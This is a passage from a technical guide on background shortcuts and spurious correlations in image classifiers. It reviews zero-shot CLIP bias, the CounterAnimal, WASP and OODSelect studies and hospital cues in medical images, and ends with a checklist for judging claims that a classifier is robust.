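AutoBackSwap did less well on Spawrious. On the hard many-to-many test, where the training correlation is also 100%, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%. In the SupER paper's own experiments, SupER reached 79.9% on the hard version, while standard training scored a similar 50.7%. On a new set of generated pictures of four kinds of vehicle, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, and to 90.1% with a full set of masks.

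### Using no training images at all

Zero-shot classification doesn't use the task's training images, so a correlation between class and background in those images can't affect it. In Zaazou and Thomas's tests, its worst-group accuracy was about 51% for both CLIP and SigLIP 2. A linear probe does better than this at 95% correlation, but at 100% its worst-group accuracy is less than half that of zero-shot classification. The developer would then do better to use zero-shot classification than to train a probe.

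BAP and AutoBackSwap are far ahead of zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, where a large CLIP model reached only 31.5%. But on the hard many-to-many test of Spawrious, the same model reached 79.9% without training, compared with AutoBackSwap's 64.3%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because dogs are common in web images and the breeds aren't strongly tied to these backgrounds there.

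Another option is to use a model that accepts instructions and tell it to ignore the background. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached 70.6% on Waterbirds with that instruction in its prompt and did much worse without it.

### Which method suits which resources

A developer who can still collect some minority images should usually do that first. Tens of images per group can be enough for balanced retraining, which doesn't require changing the encoder.

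If that is impossible but someone can spend a few hours marking objects, AutoBackSwap is the natural choice for a single task. The developer could also train only a head on a frozen encoder's embeddings of the swapped images. Roder and Schweighofer didn't test this, but frozen encoders did well with balanced sets of real images, so it is worth trying before fine-tuning a whole network.

BAP makes more sense when several tasks involve the same kind of object, because the developer retrains the encoder once and then fits only a head for each task, which takes little compute. It requires at least a few dozen cutouts, a supply of varied scenes and enough compute to retrain the encoder. It is a poor choice if other users of the same encoder need it to recognise places.

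If there are no masks, SupER can be used with only a word for the kind of object, though it still trains a whole network. Unlabelled photographs from where the classifier will be used are useful if they include the combinations of object and background missing from the training images. If none of these is available, the fallback is zero-shot classification, which works best for objects that are common on the web in many settings.

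## Shortcuts already present in the pretrained encoder

Zero-shot classification avoids biases in the task's training images, but it still inherits biases from the images and captions used to pretrain the encoder. On Waterbirds, Zaazou and Thomas measured a zero-shot accuracy for CLIP of 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group. For SigLIP 2, they measured 72.4% on average and 50.9% on the worst group.

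### Background or class names?

A zero-shot classifier is in effect a linear head whose weights are the text embeddings of the class names, here "waterbird" and "landbird". These names are awkward because web captions are more likely to mention a gull or a mallard than a waterbird, and because "waterbird" contains "water", so its embedding may match a picture of a lake.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used bird species names instead of the broad names. Their classifier finds the best-matching species and then looks up whether it is a waterbird or a landbird. CLIP ViT-L/14 reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% this way, compared with the 27.3% that Adila and colleagues reported for the same design with the broad names. A much smaller CLIP ResNet-50 reached 72.9%.

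The background still matters when the names are good. Rubinstein and colleagues used exact masks to replace it with plain grey, and enlarged the bird to fill the picture. Worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, which removes about four-fifths of the remaining errors, though some of the gain may come from the enlargement. An older paper, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), reports that CLIP's accuracy fell from 88.3% over water to 70.1% over land for waterbirds, and from 99.1% over land to 90.5% over water for landbirds.

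Zaazou and Thomas's method, BAP, retrains the encoder to ignore backgrounds. This raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy to 72.1% for CLIP but only to 59.1% for SigLIP 2. Linear heads on the same retrained encoders exceeded 91%, so the remaining zero-shot errors probably come from the class names or from damage that retraining did to the match between images and text.

Most of the zero-shot failure on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from the text embeddings. Fitting a head to balanced images works well on the same frozen encoders, so developers who can do this can avoid most of the failure.

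Ambiguous names also cause errors for classes other than birds. *From What to How* (2025) describes more than 220 cases in which CLIP matches an ImageNet class name to the wrong pictures. Some of these names have two meanings, such as "crane", and others are compounds, such as "Egyptian cat". Other errors come from writing in the image or from true visual shortcuts. CLIP was less affected by the visual shortcuts than ordinary linear classifiers were, but it handled ambiguous names and writing much worse.

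### CounterAnimal

Pasted birds can't show which associations an encoder has picked up from real photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal for this purpose, in four steps:

1. Collect 300–800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings.
2. Remove photographs that are mislabelled or damaged, or that don't show the animal clearly.
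3. Label each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.
4. Classify the photographs with one CLIP model, choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Keep an animal if accuracy differs by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy forms the easy group, and the one with the lowest forms the hard group.

The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used in step 4 recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

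The table shows accuracy averaged over the 45 animals. LAION is a public collection of web images and captions, and DataComp is a more strictly filtered one. The last column comes from a second version of the dataset, for which Wang and colleagues repeated step 4 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop in second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
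| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used in step 4) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
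| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard photographs, though the drop was generally smaller for larger models. Increasing the training data for ViT-B/16 from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Filtering the data helped more, since the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp had a much smaller drop than the one trained on twice as many LAION images.

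#### Are ImageNet models more robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to the shortcuts in CounterAnimal. The advantage shrinks when the models compared are equally accurate on the easy photographs. The ImageNet ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION score nearly the same as each other on both the easy and hard groups. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 both score about 85% on the easy group, but the ViT-B/16 scores 5 points higher on the hard group. The ImageNet models were also trained on the same 1,000 classes used in the test, whereas CLIP was given only the class names.

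The choice of model in step 4 also affects the results. In the second version, the drops were much larger for ImageNet models but changed little for most CLIP models, and Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models were now more robust than ImageNet models. A model used to help choose the photographs will appear less robust on them, partly because the selection also picks up its chance errors. Just averaging 80 differently worded descriptions of each class cut the drop for the CLIP model used in step 4 from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

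The two versions are better evidence that both kinds of pretraining leave shortcuts, and that the shortcuts differ, than that either kind is safer.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the easy backgrounds are the common ones by searching a LAION collection for each animal and counting the backgrounds among the top results. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Ostriches, for example, appeared on the ground 30 times and never in water. One exception was the jaguar, whose "easy" background is water but which appeared in trees three times and never in water.

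#### Why captions don't prevent the shortcut

Wang and colleagues prove that captions naming the object don't always prevent background shortcuts in a simplified, linear version of CLIP's training. If the background carries a strong enough signal and nearly always accompanies the object, the image encoder learns to match the background to the object's name. Zero-shot accuracy is then poor on images where the object appears without its usual background.

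In one test, CLIP was fine-tuned on images of objects with coloured backgrounds, where each class had its own background colour in 80% of the images. Training with captions made it no more robust than ordinary training with class labels, even when the captions named the background colour as well as the object.

### How much of the drop is due to the background?

An animal's posture can change with the setting, as with the swimming dogs in NICO++. For example, a flamingo in the sky is flying.

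Rubinstein and colleagues masked the backgrounds in CounterAnimal to test how much they contribute to the accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups of photographs. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, masking reduced the gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained. For two CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed. They conclude that many of the hard photographs are harder to classify for reasons other than their backgrounds.

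Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, use a different method and reach a more sceptical conclusion. They divide an image into regions, block each region in turn inside CLIP, and measure how much the match with the predicted class drops. They count an error as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie mainly in the background.

With CLIP ViT-B/16, only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% of those in the hard group were background-driven. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so background-driven errors occurred on about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. The background would then explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. About 60% of the errors were confusions between classes that look alike, such as jaguar and cheetah.

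This method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. If the scores for "jaguar" and "cheetah" are almost tied, a small contribution from the grass can decide the answer, even though most of each score comes from the animal. Agarwal and colleagues would count that as a confusion between similar animals, but masking the grass would correct it. The masking result is therefore the better estimate, although it comes from a different encoder and the masked animals were also enlarged. In that result, the background explained 6.5 of 15 points.

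Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to control the other factors. They took 50 ImageNet photographs of each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, including beaches and kitchens. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. Unlike the background gap in ImageNet-9, this drop includes any accuracy lost to the editing itself, because the comparison is with unedited photographs.

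### Finding associations that nobody has listed

CounterAnimal and COVAR test associations that a person thought to label. An encoder trained on billions of images may have many others.

#### SpurLens

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. For each object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with it, and several filters remove poor suggestions. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each suggested thing is visible. SpurLens compares the model's answers for the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and keeps the suggestion with the largest gap between the two groups.

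Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It was also seven times as likely to report a nonexistent hydrant in a street scene as in an unrelated scene. On COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% with the associated cue to 67.6% without it. Selecting the largest of many gaps tends to exaggerate its size, but Hosseini and colleagues found larger gaps than those from a random baseline.

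Such a model combines an image encoder with a language model, and either could be the source of the bias. Hosseini and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder and found spurious biases there too, so the language model is not the only cause. However, a linear classifier can also learn a shortcut from the photographs used to fit it, so this is weaker evidence about the encoder than a test without fitting.

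Warning the model in the prompt about the misleading feature didn't help much. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues found that a general warning helped more, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 43% to 58% on generated images with misleading cues. Accuracy on ordinary questions was about 80%. Their benchmark covers 124 associations identified from GPT-4o's mistakes, and backgrounds are only one of six types. A third of the associations involve objects that often appear together. For example, ski poles lead a model to say that a person walking is skiing.

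#### WASP

*WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) examines the head's weights instead of its errors, so the method doesn't need photographs that contradict the shortcut. It starts with a zero-shot head, whose weights are the class-name embeddings, and trains it on the task. During training, the weights move away from the class names and towards whatever else predicts the labels.

The researchers collect phrases from automatic captions of the training images and use a language model to discard those that name a class. They score each remaining phrase by

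(class weights · phrase embedding) − (lowest such product for any class).

A high score means that the phrase matches the class much better than it matches some other class. For an ImageNet head on CLIP ViT-L/14, "firemen" scored highly for the class "fire truck". The researchers then generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier had recognised every peafowl in plain pictures, but it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of these and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in 30.1%, so the association isn't unique to CLIP.

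WASP was designed to find what a head learns from the task's images, not what the encoder learned in pretraining. But a developer could compute the same score before training the head, using the class-name embeddings as weights. A high score at that stage suggests that the association comes from the encoder, while a score that rises during training suggests that it comes from the task data.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that fitting an ImageNet head to CLIP's frozen image encoder significantly lowered its effective robustness. It also reports that the same classes tended to depend on spurious cues across 89 models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Switching encoders may therefore leave a class's shortcut in place.

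### Hospitals and scanners

In medical images, the inherited association may be with the hospital or scanner. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the source of a chest X-ray almost perfectly. In pathology, *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian and colleagues, 2023), cited by Zaazou and Thomas, found that deep networks can predict which site supplied a tissue image in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. A general encoder may record differences between sources even if it has never trained on medical images, because contrast, sharpness and colour are ordinary visual properties.

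Hospital information in an embedding can affect a diagnosis, as the earlier worked calculation shows. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and 30% of patients have the disease at hospital A but only 3% at hospital B. The embedding separates ill from healthy patients with d = 1.5. The head with the highest average accuracy misses an ill patient with probability Φ(L/(2d) − d), where L is the logarithm of the ratio of healthy to ill patients. If the embedding records the hospital, the head can use a different L for each hospital.

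| Embedding | Ill patients missed at A | Ill patients missed at B |
|---|---|---|
| Records the hospital | 11% | 37% |
| Does not record the hospital | 17% | 17% |

In return, false alarms at hospital B fall from 2.1% to 0.4% of healthy patients, which may be a good tradeoff while the disease stays rare there. If hospital B then opens a specialist clinic and 30% of its patients are ill, the head will still miss 37% of the ill patients.

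Benchmarks that rank medical encoders by diagnostic accuracy don't measure how much each one relies on hospital cues, even when the test images come from other institutions. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders on 816,183 X-rays from seven collections in four countries. DINOv3 was the best starting point for adult X-rays at 512 × 512 pixels, and it kept its advantage on images from other institutions. Testing on such images is useful because hospital cues from the training data are less likely to help there.

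The collections also differ in the share of X-rays taken from front to back, which ranges from zero in two Vietnamese collections to 85% in one from the United States. A classifier trained on several collections could use this difference to guess which collection an image came from.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that frozen embeddings from the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 did worse than fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million parameters. This gives developers a reason to fine-tune, but fine-tuning can add shortcuts from the task data to those the encoder already has.

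### Testing an encoder before adopting it

A developer can check for inherited shortcuts with a few hundred labelled images from the intended task:

1. **Fit a head to balanced groups.** If accuracy is still lower in unusual settings, either the encoder represents the object less well there or those photographs are harder.
2. **Swap the backgrounds.** This separates the two explanations, because the object stays the same.
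3. **Remove the object.** Run the classifier on typical scenes without the object, such as streets without hydrants. If it often predicts the object with high confidence, the scene alone is enough.
4. **Change the class names.** For zero-shot classification, repeat the test with specific names, such as species. A large improvement means that the original names were part of the problem.
5. **Search for unexpected associations.** With an image-text encoder, score a list of phrases against each class name as in WASP, then test the highest-scoring ones on photographs.

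The groups need to be large enough to show a difference. With 100 images in each of two groups and accuracy near 80%, the gap in accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. With 400 images in each, that threshold falls to about 6 points.

For medical images, the developer should also fit a linear head that predicts the hospital from the embedding, separately for each diagnosis. Otherwise, the head could predict the hospital from signs of the disease if the disease is more common at some hospitals than others. An AUC near 0.5 means that a linear head predicts the hospital little better than chance.

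A high AUC shows only that the embedding contains information about the hospital, not that a diagnostic head relies on it, as with DINOv2 and the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The developer should therefore train one diagnostic head on the original images and another on a subset in which the disease is equally common at every hospital, then test both at a hospital that supplied no training images. If the second head does clearly better, the first probably relied on hospital information. The developer can then keep the second head or try using projection to remove that information from the embedding.

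## How to judge a claim that a classifier is robust

A developer who can't test every encoder has to rely on published comparisons. The main evidence in Mehta and colleagues' 2022 paper, *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, is a linear probe on a frozen ViT-H/14. The probe reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.2% for group DRO. Even if both figures are correct, that isn't enough to justify the claim in the title.

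### Compare methods on the same encoder

ViT-H/14 has about 25 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50 behind the group DRO figure, so the comparison changes the encoder and the training method at once. Mehta and colleagues also fitted a probe to a frozen ResNet-50, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Method | Encoder | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | ResNet-50, frozen | Validation | 69.7% |
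| Standard training | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Validation | 72.6% |
| LfF | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Validation | 78.0% |
| EIIL | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Validation | 78.7% |
| JTT | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Validation | 86.7% |
| SSA | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Validation | 89.0% |
| Group DRO | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Training and validation | 89.2% |
| Linear probe | ViT-H/14, frozen | Validation | 90.1% |

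LfF, EIIL, JTT and SSA all estimate which training images need extra weight. With the same network design, the probe ranks last. Switching the probe to ViT-H/14 adds 20 points, which is evidence that the encoder matters a great deal. The gain doesn't show that a probe is better than group DRO, because the comparison doesn't include group DRO on ViT-H/14.

The result also required an unusually good encoder. Mehta and colleagues fitted probes to 28 sets of pretrained weights, and only the probe on this encoder scored above 89.2%. The next best reached 87.4%.

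The paper's overall accuracies are not comparable either. The 97.3% it lists for standard training must be weighted by the training proportions, because a plain average over the test images could be at most 97.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the test set, and the model classifies only 72.6% of them correctly, which alone lowers the plain average by 3.0 points. Mehta and colleagues describe their own figure as the accuracy across all images, which suggests a plain average. If so, the comparison understates how well their probes do on images like the training set.

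### Check which labels guided the settings

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They compared nine methods on seven image datasets covering different domains and found that carefully tuned standard training did as well as the best of them. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), their work showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent testing.

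Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on tuning. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained more than 5,000 networks and found that a poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by over 70%, even within carefully chosen ranges. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then reran the best three with three random seeds each. Tuning a new method this thoroughly but copying other methods' scores from older papers can favour the new method.

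Mehta and colleagues tuned the probe with background labels for the validation images. Most of the competing methods in the table also needed these labels, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But a developer who has the labels can instead use them for balanced retraining, which did far better than the plain probe on a frozen ResNet-50.

If a paper claims that its method needs no group labels, the developer should look for a result whose settings were chosen using average accuracy or the accuracy of each class. Without such a result, the paper has not shown that the settings can be chosen without group labels.

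### Look for missing rivals and small margins

Mehta and colleagues describe balanced retraining (DFR) in their text but omit it from their results table. Kirichenko and colleagues had published the method eight months earlier, reporting a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% with a fine-tuned ResNet-50. This is higher than the 90.1% from the much larger ViT-H/14, and DFR needs labels for the same validation images.

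The lead over group DRO is also too small to mean much. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both classifiers, the 0.9-point lead amounts to about six of 642 birds. With 642 images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.2 points. The paper's margin of ±0.91 is the variation between three training runs and doesn't include the uncertainty from the limited number of test birds. Picking the best of 28 encoders also tends to select one whose score was raised slightly by luck.

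### Test on more than one dataset

Mehta and colleagues tested only Waterbirds. Plain probes did poorly on CelebA, so success on one shortcut doesn't guarantee success on another.

Testing on both Waterbirds and CelebA still leaves some kinds of data untested. Joshi and colleagues point out that both datasets have only two classes and a shortcut that networks learn very early in training. They built SpuCoSun, a dataset with four classes and 16 groups. One version has a shortcut that networks learn quickly, and another has a shortcut that they learn more slowly.

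A method that infers the groups needs testing on a shortcut the network learns slowly as well as one it learns quickly. JTT infers them from the early mistakes of an ordinary classifier, which are less informative about the groups when the network learns the shortcut slowly. Its worst-group accuracy was 63.5% with the fast shortcut and 55.8% with the slow one, although standard training did slightly better with the slow one. Balanced retraining, which uses known groups, reached 68.2% with the fast shortcut and 67.3% with the slow one.

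### What Waterbirds measures after large-scale pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of an encoder, and their advice applies especially after large-scale pretraining. With balanced retraining, their frozen ConvNeXt Large beat the best published result they knew of, although the encoder had never been trained on Waterbirds. Its pretraining data included many of the benchmark's bird types, so its high score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on objects missing from the pretraining data.

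Izmailov and colleagues included satellite images and chest X-rays because these look unlike ImageNet photographs, so a network has to learn more from the task itself. On the satellite images, fine-tuning improved every encoder they tested, and the best worst-group accuracy after balanced retraining was only 50.6%.

#### Shared photographs

The encoder's pretraining data may even include the photographs of the test birds. The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB, and Caltech's page for CUB warns that its images overlap with ImageNet's. The page advises caution with any network pretrained on ImageNet or other Flickr photographs, because the pretraining images may include CUB's test images.

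An encoder's pretraining data may include the photographs used to build the test set. Pasting a bird onto a new scene doesn't remove this problem, because the encoder can still recognise the bird. The overlap can't by itself explain the success of ViT-H/14, since encoders pretrained only on ImageNet may have been trained on the same photographs and none scored above 70%. The overlap matters most when a paper compares an ImageNet encoder with one that wasn't trained on these images.

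Yu (2024) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that supervised ImageNet weights can leak information about test images in other benchmarks too. The effect was clearest when the test images resembled ImageNet and absent when they looked very different from it. Training from scratch would avoid the leak, but many of these datasets are too small for that. A more practical check is to include a test dataset that looks unlike the pretraining images.

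#### Label errors

Waterbirds assigns its labels by species, so one mistake would mislabel every image of that species. The test set has about 29 images per species, half of them on land. If one landbird species were wrongly assigned to the waterbird class, it would account for about 14 of the 642 "waterbirds on land", or 2.3%. That is more than twice the probe's lead over group DRO. Checking the classes assigned to the 200 species takes little time and is worth doing before relying on differences of one or two points.

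### When benchmarks disagree

Using several benchmarks is less helpful if they rank the methods differently. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on both benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the different rankings aren't explained by the methods all scoring about the same on one of them.

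They propose three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass:

1. Standard training should fail on some groups. The measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups.
2. Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across the methods.
3. The benchmark should agree most with others where the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty.

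#### The statistic K

The third test requires a way to measure that difficulty. Bell and colleagues train two copies of a network, one by standard training and one with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compute

K = log [P(correct labels of the worst test group, reweighted network) ÷ P(correct labels of the worst test group, standard network)].

If the reweighted network gives a waterbird on land an 80% probability of being a waterbird and the standard network gives it 20%, the log ratio for that picture is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. A large K means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. If K is near zero or negative, something other than the shortcut probably makes the task hard.

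K gave sensible values on two new datasets. Citybirds replaces the land and water in Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, and has the same K as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants groups its photographs by continent, which a classifier can hardly detect, and its K is low. Calculating K with group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values, with a correlation of 0.97. However, K becomes unreliable when many of the group labels are wrong.

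For the third test, Bell and colleagues measured how quickly the agreement between two benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows. A higher number in the last column means a better result:

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
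| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests, while Animals vs. Plants and the text benchmark MultiNLI fail only the third. ImageNetBG here means the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-9, grouped by class because they have no background labels. The result therefore isn't evidence against the background gap, which compares the same objects on different backgrounds.

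The tests leave room for judgement. Animals vs. Plants passes the second test with a spread of 3.0 points, while ImageNetBG fails it with 2.2. The results of the third test also depend on only a few benchmarks. Citybirds uses the same birds and group sizes as Waterbirds, so they were likely to agree, which improves both their scores.

CelebA passes Bell and colleagues' tests, but they argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark because it treats gender as two categories assigned by an annotator.

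#### How much the disagreement means

NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so its worst group seems to be hard for reasons other than the shortcut. A method designed to remove shortcuts could therefore do badly on NICO++ and still be useful on other datasets.

Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, the worst-group accuracies listed for NICO++ are 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, or 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. They averaged three runs per method, so these scores would fit a worst group of only 15 photographs. The standard error of one run would then be about 12 points, and DFR's low rank could easily be due to chance. The top of the Waterbirds ranking wasn't stable either, since a method called LISA came first in their own runs instead of DFR.

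#### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. It beat the alternatives on four datasets and tied on one.

The evidence for the recipe is weak, however. Three of its four outright wins were by less than half a point, and on MetaShift it lost 7.7 points. Across the eight datasets, it averaged 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for ReSample, the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks. ReSample shows the minority groups more often during training.

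ReSample, reweighting by group size, group DRO and CRT (which retrains the head) did well nearly everywhere. All four are simple to run when the groups are known, so they make good baselines for any new method.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

A benchmark can use new settings without testing for shortcuts. In the cow and camel example, if 94% of the animals on a new farm stood on their usual ground, the rule based on ground would still score higher than the rule based on shape.

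In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks resemble this farm. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a classifier's reliance on spurious features. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, finds that a benchmark is reliable when the spurious correlation reverses or becomes weak enough in the test images.

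A dataset may be a poor test of robustness to shortcuts if it shows accuracy on the line, a pattern in which classifiers that are more accurate on familiar images are also more accurate on unfamiliar ones. A shortcut that helps on familiar images and hurts on unfamiliar ones should break this pattern, because classifiers that rely on it more would gain accuracy on the familiar images and lose it on the others. Salaudeen and colleagues found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they checked. Standard training often does best on such datasets, perhaps because using every correlation is the right strategy there.

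The worked calculation for Waterbirds suggests a limit to this argument. As the encoder improves, average accuracy and accuracy on waterbirds on land rise together, even though the background is misleading for every bird in that group and every head applies the same background penalty. A benchmark with a harmful shift can therefore show accuracy on the line if the classifiers differ mainly in how well they recognise the object.

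A rising line is a reason to check how the background correlation changes between training and test, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is harmless. The line is more informative if the classifiers differ in how much they rely on the background, for example because they were trained at different correlation strengths. It is also best to plot the line before applying any remedy. Izmailov and colleagues found an almost perfect line on Waterbirds after balanced retraining, as expected once the heads no longer rely much on the background.

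Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarises the paper's advice that researchers should prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results across datasets, and choose settings on data that reflect the intended use.

### Averages that hide failures

Even where accuracy on the line holds for a whole test set, it may fail for a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a method called OODSelect:

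1. Train hundreds or thousands of different classifiers on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar images.
2. Record which of the unfamiliar test images each classifier gets right.
3. Search for a subset of the unfamiliar images, of a chosen size, on which the classifiers with higher familiar accuracy do worst.
4. Check the result on classifiers that played no part in the search.

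The table shows the largest subset they found in five test sets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on the subset:

| Test images | Total | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from another dataset (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
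| Camera-trap pictures from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on the 55,000 images that make up 77% of them. The advantage of the classifiers with higher familiar accuracy must therefore come from the remaining 23%. A hospital that chose a classifier by its average accuracy could get one that does worse on most of its patients.

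A search for low correlations could find them by chance, so the controls matter. Randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that classifiers most often misclassified had a correlation near zero. The results also held when the search and the check used different families of networks, although the correlations became weaker.

These controls don't fully rule out wrong labels. If an X-ray is mislabeled, a better classifier is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Some weaker classifiers will match the wrong label, so a mislabeled image may not be one that nearly every classifier gets wrong. A search for images on which better classifiers do worse could therefore collect many mislabeled ones.

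OODSelect also doesn't identify the shortcut. Certain diseases of the lining of the lung appeared in 68% of a selected set of X-rays and 61% of the full test set, but this difference doesn't explain why better classifiers failed. For the natural photographs, the researchers asked models to describe what set the subsets apart, but the answers, such as "extreme weather conditions", were inconsistent. OODSelect can show a developer which images to examine, but a background swap is still necessary to establish the cause.

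Zero-shot image-text models did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets were between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as robustness, because these models never trained on the familiar images and may have seen both sets during pretraining. The subsets therefore can't show that an encoder is free of shortcuts, but they could help test a head fitted to its embeddings. The researchers have released the subsets, so a developer can run this test without training thousands of classifiers.

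### A short checklist

1. Compare methods on the same encoder, and encoders with the same method.
2. List every group label used, including those for choosing settings.
3. Look for balanced retraining and group DRO among the rivals, tuned as carefully as the new method.
4. Convert the winning margin into a number of test images, and compare it with the standard error.
5. Look for results on at least two kinds of shortcut, including one dataset unlike the pretraining images.
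6. Check whether the pretraining data contain the test classes or the test photographs.
7. Confirm that standard training fails on the benchmark, and that the background correlation weakens or reverses in the test images.
8. Read the accuracy and size of each group, and look for a background swap that shows what causes the errors.
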